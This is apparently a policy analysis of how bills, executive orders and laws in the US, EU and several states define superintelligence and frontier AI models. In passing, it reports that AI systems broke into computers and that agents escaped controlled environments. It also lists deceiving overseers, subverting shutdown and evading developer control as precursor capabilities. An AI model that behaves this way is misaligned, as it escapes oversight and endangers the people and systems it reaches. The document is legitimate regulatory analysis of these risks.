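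Accounts of the bill differ on what would happen to a system with one of these abilities. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display them. Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* refers to a prohibition on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, which would apply to how people use a system. According to the September 23 press release, the new federal department would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands.

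If deception were only a warning sign, the department could examine a system that lied to its testers and order changes. But if any system able to deceive people were illegal, the ban could cover nearly every chatbot, since a chatbot can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. The drafters could avoid this by limiting the ban to systems that deceive their developers or overseers, much as Hawley and Blumenthal do in their definition of "scheming behavior".

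Self-modification is also a matter of degree. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Ganglani points out that software that automatically searches for better training settings already does a weak form of this. A person may still choose the goal, start the search and approve the result, so a rule would have to specify how much of the work people must do. A rule that covered only improvement without human input would be easy to evade if a single click counted as input.

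Still, the precursor list addresses a serious weakness in a ban triggered by superhuman performance. A company could try to stay just below that level by building a system that matches AI researchers, then run thousands of copies to design its successor. Officials who waited for proof of superhuman performance might act too late, but with a precursor rule they could step in when the system began to take over the research.

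### The pause at 10^25 operations

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI systems. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is one-tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the pause but outside S. 2938's testing program. Based on the figures in Heim and Koessler's example, about 1,000 A100 chips running at full speed could reach 10^25 operations in a year.

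A developer would know whether the pause applied to a planned model but would be much less sure when the pause would end. According to Stan, the new department must first be fully staffed and have set clear rules. Government departments nearly always have vacancies, and a Congress that disliked the department could refuse to fund it. If "fully staffed" has its ordinary meaning, the pause could last many years. According to the press release, the regulator need only be "up and running" with rules and a review process in place, which is easier to achieve.

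Stan reports that, after the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. These requirements go much further than S. 2938, which would let a developer release a model regardless of its test results, as long as the developer had cooperated with testing.

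Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". A small model that reads medical scans could stay well below 10^25 operations, but a medical company that relied on a larger general-purpose model might have to wait, even if its own product posed little danger.

### How the layers fit together

| Line | Who would probably decide | What would follow |
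|---|---|---|
| 10^25 or more operations | The developer, with the department checking the figure | A pause, then a charter and approval before release |
| Precursor characteristics | The department, after testing | A ban on the system or removal of the ability |
| Superintelligence | The department when it supervises destruction, and the courts when they impose punishment | A permanent ban, destruction of the system, prison and the closure of companies |

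Each layer partly makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Compute is easy to count, but a cleverly designed model could become dangerous with less than 10^25 operations. The ban on superintelligence has no compute threshold, so it would still apply to that model. Finding the model would be the harder problem, because its developer might not have needed a charter or submitted a plan.

A board of AI experts would advise the department, but nothing in the summaries gives the board the power to decide whether a system is a superintelligence. The department and the courts could also disagree on that question. Officials could conclude from their tests that a system exceeded people in most domains and have it destroyed. At a later trial, prosecutors would have to convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, and the developer could present its own experts and list of domains.

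The penalties also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans and pauses. Prosecutors could therefore use emails and research plans to show that a company was trying to build a superintelligence, without proving that it had succeeded. Accidents would be harder to prosecute. A training run could produce abilities that nobody at the company expected, and the sponsors' summaries don't mention whether a developer must know what it is building. American courts often require proof of knowledge for serious crimes even when a statute omits it.

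Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. For companies, the sponsors propose the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Ganglani contrasts this with fines under the EU's AI Act, which are capped at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover and which a large company might treat as a business expense.

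Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison makes sense if superintelligence could kill on the same scale. It works less well for enforcement, because inspectors can identify plutonium with instruments, while a superintelligence would run on the same kinds of chips as an ordinary chatbot.

### The case for the bill and the objections

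The sponsors mainly argue that AI companies admit to losing control of their systems and should not be allowed to make them more powerful. Sanders's office cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It also points out that all three companies had said they would stop or pause development in some circumstances if their safeguards fell behind. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

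These incidents support the pause and the precursor rules more directly than the ban on superintelligence, because the systems involved could already break into computers, whether or not they exceeded people in most domains. To justify the permanent ban, supporters also have to argue that much stronger systems would be harder to control and that better safeguards would not solve the problem.

Some people who work on AI find this convincing. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who warned that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for the company, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The support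 of two employees doesn't show how common this view is among people who work on AI.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, shares the sponsors' concern but did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He did not say in that statement which parts of the bill go too far. Earlier in September, he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement between the United States and China.

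China is also central to the argument that the United States cannot safely slow down alone. Sanders responds that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union and that the United States could reach an agreement with China too. The bill would make an international ban official American policy and have the new department work on it with the State Department, but the domestic pause would start before any agreement existed. Casar responded to critics of that plan by saying that relying on companies' voluntary promises "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for binding rules, but it does not address the worry that China might continue while American companies wait.

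An agreement would also need a threshold that lets each country check the other's compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on training compute, with inspectors tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. The paper also proposes restricting research that advances toward superintelligence. Chinese and American officials could more easily agree on the number of chips in a building than on whether a secret model outperforms people in most domains.

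Another objection is that warnings of an AI apocalypse exaggerate the technology's power and distract from its present effects on people. Sanders told reporters he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel". His reply depends on whether a false alarm would do less harm than ignoring a real danger. A pause could prevent a catastrophe if the danger is real, but if it is not, patients might wait longer for treatments that AI could have helped discover.

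### Progress and related proposals

Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate bill, S. 5493, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, were both still in committee after the November 2026 elections. Before the elections, Sanders said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). He and Casar wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress.

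Democrats won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona then called for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Voters also approved about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures restricting data centers. Landes cautions against treating these as votes against advanced AI, since people mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Like S. 2938, the bills will expire in early January, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce them.

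Other members of Congress are working on rules that may not need a definition of superintelligence. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office lists "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" among the terms the act's discussion draft would define. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that, after AI agents escaped controlled environments, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills.

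British lawmakers have also sought to ban superintelligent AI. One called it a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The firm reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

President Trump opposes restrictions like those in the Sanders–Casar bill and could veto a new version if it passed. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he said of superintelligence at the United Nations, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." In the same speech, however, he announced the change that made "super intelligence" the federal government's name for all artificial intelligence.

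## "Super intelligence" in White House documents of 2026

President Trump announced "super intelligence" as the new name for AI in a UN speech on September 22, 2026, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Within two weeks, the term, written as two words, appeared in the names of talks with China, an executive order, an accord with six companies and a federal task force. Only the executive order defines the term.

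| Document or body | Date | Definition of "super intelligence" | What it covers in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | September 25 | None in the White House's announcement | Talks on risks and benefits, and a channel for "SI incidents" |
| Executive Order 14434 | September 29 | The same as AI in an existing statute | The words that federal agencies use |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 29 | None in its commitments | "Frontier models", mainly those of the six companies that signed |
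| Super Intelligence Force | October 4 | None in Trump's announcement | A report on AI, and the government's dealings with companies and the public |

In all four, the term means AI in general. None of them depends on a machine outperforming people.

### The order that changed the name

Executive Order 14434 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, reports, websites and policy documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprints the full text. The opening section says the strongest current models do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

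The order defines super intelligence using the broad definition of AI from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, so the term covers more than those models. It includes spam filters and probably thermostats that learn their owners' habits. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

Trump seems to have chosen the term for how it sounds. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that he considered "extreme", "superior" and "supreme" at the White House that day, then called "super" "the best word of all". Hindustan Times links the new name to AI's unpopularity. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 percent of people preferred stricter limits on AI, and 73 percent would oppose a new data center in their community.

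The order has little legal effect. According to *What’s In A Name?*, a client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, it changes no statute, puts no obligation on private parties and contains no penalty. Its definition applies only for the purposes of the order, "except where otherwise provided by law". If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar ban, a court would use the ban's own definition to decide whether a chatbot was illegal, even if a federal website had called the chatbot super intelligence.

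The new usage could still make official writing harder to follow. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, the Department of Energy would have to tell Congress whether AI systems could reach "artificial superintelligence". If the department also followed the order, its report would use "super intelligence" for the AI systems themselves and "artificial superintelligence" for what they might become.

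### The definition Congress may receive

The order treats its own definition as temporary. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to send the president proposed legislation with a federal definition of super intelligence. The proposal must reflect the capabilities in the order's opening section and assess whether the new definition should replace the one for AI.

Those capabilities would be hard to turn into a test. According to the order, today's systems "amplify human ingenuity" and "unlock new forms of creativity", but a pocket calculator also amplified the ingenuity of many engineers. A test would need something measurable, such as a score on a set of tasks, and the order includes no such measure.

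A narrow definition could also unintentionally remove simpler systems from the scope of existing laws. If Congress limited super intelligence to the most capable models and then replaced "AI" with that term in every law, a law on how agencies use AI to process benefit claims might no longer cover the simple scoring program that decides the claims. Arnold & Porter makes the general point that a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under existing laws. A definition as broad as the present one would avoid this problem, but it would change only the name.

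The order doesn't require the White House to publish the proposal, and it does not appear to have done so.

Trump has also tried to extend the term to private companies. According to Arnold & Porter, he posted on October 8 that the White House considers people who use the old name "THE ENEMY", but he mentioned no penalty. After the November elections he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech. The new term could also mislead investors, which the SEC exists partly to prevent. An investor who reads that a small software firm sells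 "super intelligence" might think its product is far more powerful than it is.

### One dialogue with two names

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in late September. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", at which the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which the White House also set up a channel for "SI incidents" and promised another exchange by November. According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

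The Chinese government's statements refer to "AI" rather than "super intelligence". The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A Chinese spokesperson quoted in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* said that China respected the American wording, but kept referring to AI.

China's name describes the talks better. If "super intelligence" had its usual meaning, there might be no incidents to report through the incident channel, since few people would agree that such a system exists. If it means any AI, an incident could be a driverless taxi's minor crash in Wuhan, which neither government is likely to want to discuss. An American official who learned that a Chinese company's AI agent had broken into a port's computers would probably use the channel, but couldn't tell from the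 announcement whether the event qualified.

A better definition of "incident" would help more here than a definition of super intelligence. The two governments could agree, for instance, to notify each other when an AI system gains unauthorized access to computers in the other country. The officials on duty would then need to know what the system had done, which they can often establish, but not how intelligent it was.

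It isn't clear how much the White House wants from the dialogue. Trump said on September 29 that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

### What the accord covers

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed a one-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Its full name is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments. Each company is to:

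- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- have an independent auditor or evaluator check them too
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this

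Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) caution in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that "super intelligence" in the accord refers broadly to AI. The accord's commitments apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", so their scope does not depend on the term.

"Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models, and statutes mostly define it by training compute. The accord's commitments set no compute threshold or test score, and they name no official to decide which models qualify. If a company sells its strongest model, a cheaper version for phones and last year's model, the strongest is clearly a frontier model. The company could include or exclude the other two and claim to be keeping its promise either way, even if last year's model were still good at hacking.

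The phrase "training and deploying" leaves unclear whether the accord covers a company that trains a very capable model and uses it only for its own research. The first commitment covers models during training, so the company should probably monitor this one, but a company that released nothing could argue that the accord was not addressed to it. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers a business that deploys a model another company trained.

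The wording also matters to companies that did not sign. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord's phrase "every company" could include Microsoft, but only if one of the models Microsoft trains counts as a frontier model.

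### A task force for "Super Intelligence Companies"

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that the force is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and "Super Intelligence Companies". Under the order's definition, the last group could include thousands of businesses, including a firm whose only product sorts invoices. Trump presumably meant the largest developers, since he presented the force as a follow-up to the accord.

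The vagueness does little harm here, as with the committee in the FUTURE of AI Act. Clayton has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do. According to Cybernews, which cites The Wall Street Journal's account of the force's charter, the force will review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to respond under powers that agencies already have.

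### Executive documents that drew a line

Four months earlier, Trump had signed a more precise document, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It uses the older name "artificial intelligence" and introduces the term "covered frontier model". Under the order, officials were to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and to set the level at which a model counts as covered. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered.

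The developer of a designated model could voluntarily give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order also directs officials to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory license or approval for new models.

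The order's threshold depends on cyber abilities alone, so it would exclude a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Because the test is classified, developers can't be sure where the threshold lies. Under the order, the framework is to let them ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, whereas the accord doesn't give them anyone to ask.

Secrecy has made the arrangement hard for outsiders to judge. The order gave officials 60 days to design it, and on September 9 advocates were still urging Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

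President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, as measured by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. Anyone could look up the benchmark scores, and the threshold would rise as models improved. But "near" was vague, and benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models once they all score close to full marks. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had called for the memorandum and ordered a review of actions taken under it, so the definition is now mainly of historical interest.

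### Whether a voluntary accord needs a definition

The accord can arguably do without a definition. The six companies that signed it all know which of their models are the most powerful, and no one faces prison for misjudging which models it covers. Negotiating a fixed threshold could have taken months, while the companies kept training models without common commitments, and the threshold might be out of date within a year. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could include a definition. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises this kind of flexibility, including the companies' freedom to choose their own auditors, but criticizes the accord for leaving the government's role unclear.

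That argument is convincing for a company that means to keep its promise, but weaker when someone has to check whether it did. An auditor can't assess a company's controls without knowing which models they should cover. The accord sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six auditors could examine six differently defined sets of models and all report no problems.

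The promises may also have more legal force than "voluntary" suggests. Arnold & Porter warns that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for deceptive practices if it broke its public commitments, and that the SEC could act against a listed company that had misled investors. Customers might write the four commitments into contracts, and courts might come to treat them as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed. In any of these disputes, a company's easiest defense would be that its model was not a frontier model. The accord suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Congress would then have to supply the missing definition of a frontier model.

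The companies could fix much of this without the government. Each could publish a list of the models it applies the four commitments to, and update it with every release. Auditors would then know which models to examine, and customers could see which ones the company had left out.

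## Laws in force that cover the strongest models without naming AGI

The White House accord applies to "frontier models" but doesn't define them. By the time the companies signed it, the European Union and three American states had defined the strongest models in law, and six members of the House had proposed a national definition. These definitions are based on how a model compares with other models, how many operations were used to train it, or what harm it might do. None of them mentions AGI or superintelligence, or requires a model to perform as well as people across most tasks.

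The EU's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's law phase in during 2027 and 2028.

### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. The model behind a chatbot can be put to any of these uses, so the act has a separate chapter for such models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces the definition, which covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many other products.

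The closest term in the definition to the "general" in AGI is "significant generality", which is a much lower standard. A model that drafts letters, summarizes reports and writes simple programs performs a wide range of tasks, but it may be far from matching people at most of what they do. The word "competently" suggests some standard of performance, but the definition does not specify one.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, filled part of this gap with guidelines in July 2025. They generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above that figure can still fall outside the definition if it does only one job, such as transcribing speech. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge,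 2025), a smaller or more efficient version of a larger model also counts if the larger one did.

The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* takes this to mean that the act regulates only models placed on the EU market. A company that keeps its most powerful model for its own research could therefore argue that the act does not apply to that model. MIRI made a similar criticism of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

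### A comparison with other models

The act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only to those "with systemic risk". These duties include testing the models for dangerous behavior, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models from theft. According to Springlex's *Article 51*, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because many people use the models or because of foreseeable harm, for example to public health or security.

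The act's recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, describes "high-impact capabilities" as abilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded" for "the most advanced" models of this kind. The EU is comparing models with each other, whereas American drafters have used the same verbs to compare machines with people.

This makes testing easier, because an official can give two models the same problems without choosing a group of people to compare them with. But the official still has to decide how many models count as "the most advanced" and which of their capabilities a model must match, since one model might lead in programming and lag in medicine. The word "recorded" adds another difficulty, because a company may never publish results for its best model.

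A standard based on comparison with other models also moves as models improve. GPT-3 was among the most advanced models of 2020, so it would have had high-impact capabilities by that year's standards, although it often failed at simple arithmetic. If one company released a model far ahead of every other, its rivals' models would no longer match the most advanced, and their providers could argue that these models had lost their high-impact capabilities, even though they were no less dangerous than before. A comparison with humans avoids this problem because people's abilities change slowly.

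The definition also does not separate AGI from other models in the same category. If the best models became as good as people at everything, they would stay in that category, with the same duties. That may suit the EU, since its officials would not have to decide whether a system was an AGI before applying the rules.

### Article 51, step by step

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model enters the stricter category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Officials are to assess capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, but the article doesn't name a benchmark or set a passing score. According to the recital, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

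The article therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this threshold or the provider learns that it will.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption by sending arguments with its notification, and the Commission then decides whether they are well enough supported (EY, 2025). EY says a provider can accept that its model is highly capable but argue that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge describes the guidelines as requiring an argument based on the model's capabilities. On that reading, a company that relied only on its good safeguards would have a weaker case.

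The chance to rebut matters more as time passes, because the definition depends on the best models of the day while the compute threshold stays fixed. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a mediocre model could show that it fell well short of the best ones. The developer would have to produce the evidence, though, whereas under the Sanders–Casar ban the burden would fall on prosecutors.

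The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. EY notes that this includes models the Commission discovers without being notified. A model trained with less than 10^25 operations could enter the category this way, which partly addresses the complaint that developers keep getting more ability out of less compute.

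Under Annex XIII, the Commission must consider a model's number of parameters (its weights), the quality or size of its data set, and its training compute. It must also consider the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex XIII*). The annex presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

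The usual definitions of AGI don't include the number of users, but it makes sense as a criterion in a law about risk. If thousands of banks and hospitals rely on the same model, an ordinary fault could do great damage even when the model is less capable than a competent clerk. The annex doesn't assign weights to its criteria, so the Commission has wide discretion, and a provider can't work out in advance whether a model below the compute threshold will qualify.

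Article 51 also directs the Commission to change the thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, the Secretary of Energy's new definition would have no effect until Congress approved it. The EU's threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the act.

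The power refers to the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, but only paragraph 2 contains a number. The Commission might therefore argue that it can also revise the capability test in paragraph 1. A cautious court would probably let the Commission add benchmarks, which the article expressly allows, but not replace the comparison with the most advanced models.

### The American threshold

The American figure of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the government on models above that threshold, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria. By the time Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the temporary threshold had already appeared in state bills.

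California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm Wiley. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 that July, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

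Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a "core regulatory template". Their definitions of the models are nearly identical. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

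The generality requirement leaves a gap. A company could use more than 10^26 operations to train a model that only designs proteins, and that model might be very good at designing toxins. The company could argue that the model was not designed for generality of output, so the model was not a foundation model and therefore could not be a frontier model.

SB 53 defines when coverage begins more carefully than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does. Its definition of "frontier developer" includes a person who has started to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves out intention but covers anyone who "initiates the training" of a frontier model, which probably has the same effect.

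All three states place the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup with no revenue would not count as large, even if it had raised billions of dollars and built the most capable model in the world. It would have to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

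| | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act (bill in the House) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| Very large developer | No such category | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
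| Help with weapons | "expert-level assistance" | "assistance that is not publicly available" |
| Who can change the thresholds | The state legislature | A Commerce Department official, but only upward |

JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* reports that New York's first definition required a compute cost of more than $100 million as well as 10^26 operations. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the smaller one cost more than $5 million in compute. The final version adopted California's simpler definition instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

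Dropping the cost test made the definition simpler, since the price of computing falls over time and companies that own their chips can calculate their computing costs in several ways. But without the distillation clause, the final law would not treat a distilled model below 10^26 operations as a frontier model, even if it had much of a frontier model's ability. The changes do make the definition more uniform across states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* advises that a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois too, if it builds or operates a frontier model there.

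### Catastrophic risk

The three states define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
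- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition refers to people in the phrase "expert-level" and in the clause about crimes. As in the House security bill, "expert-level" leaves open which experts count. The phrase applies to only one kind of help, so a model could qualify even if it were very bad at everything else. The clause about crimes mentions humans only in order to use the categories of criminal law. Those categories don't fit models perfectly, because murder usually depends on a person's state of mind. A human who opened a dam's gates by mistake and drowned a village might not be guilty of murder or assault, so the clause might not cover a model that made the same mistake.

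The words "single incident" also exclude some very large harms. If a model ran 10,000 separate frauds costing $200,000 each, its victims would lose $2 billion, but the developer could argue that no single incident came near $1 billion. The definition also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. New York and Illinois go further by defining the "person" who develops a model as a private individual or nongovernmental organization. If the Pentagon built the AGI project that Harrigan's amendment would have it study, neither law would treat the Pentagon as a frontier developer.

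The state laws use a compute threshold, not catastrophic risk, to determine which models they cover, so a dangerous model below the threshold is exempt, as it would be under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

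The states let the covered companies define which abilities are dangerous. A large developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Two companies could both comply with the law even if one set its threshold at a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen and the other at a model that helps an expert design a new one.

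This lets the people who know the models best write the tests and update them faster than a legislature could. It also gives a company a reason to set thresholds that its models won't reach soon. The laws counter that incentive mainly with publicity and enforcement. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The auditors will check compliance with the Illinois act's requirements, which include following the framework, but the act doesn't require them to judge whether a company's thresholds are too high.

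### Who may revise the state definitions

California has the most detailed procedure for updating its definitions. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can't change the definitions itself, and the legislature doesn't have to act on its report.

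The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult academics, companies and the open-source community. It must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These last three considerations are close to Schuett's requirements for a legal definition, and they favor keeping a compute threshold over adopting a comparison with people.

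New York and Illinois require less. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must report every year from 2028 and include any "recommended updates" to the law. Illinois's emergency management agency must do the same from 2029. An earlier Illinois bill, summarized in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have required a technology department to review the definitions specifically, but the enacted law doesn't require this.

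The New York office can also make rules to carry out the law. It could perhaps use them to explain how to count operations when a developer combines several training runs. It probably couldn't replace 10^26 with another number, because a regulation normally can't override the statute it implements.

### The FRONTIER Act and the weighing of benefits

The FRONTIER Act would set similar rules nationwide. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It grew out of their longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, described its target as "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models."

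The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies the states' definition of a frontier model but classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. Its revenue requirement is lower than the states', so it would cover some heavily funded companies that the states don't treat as large. It would still not cover a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing, because a developer has to meet both the spending and revenue requirements.

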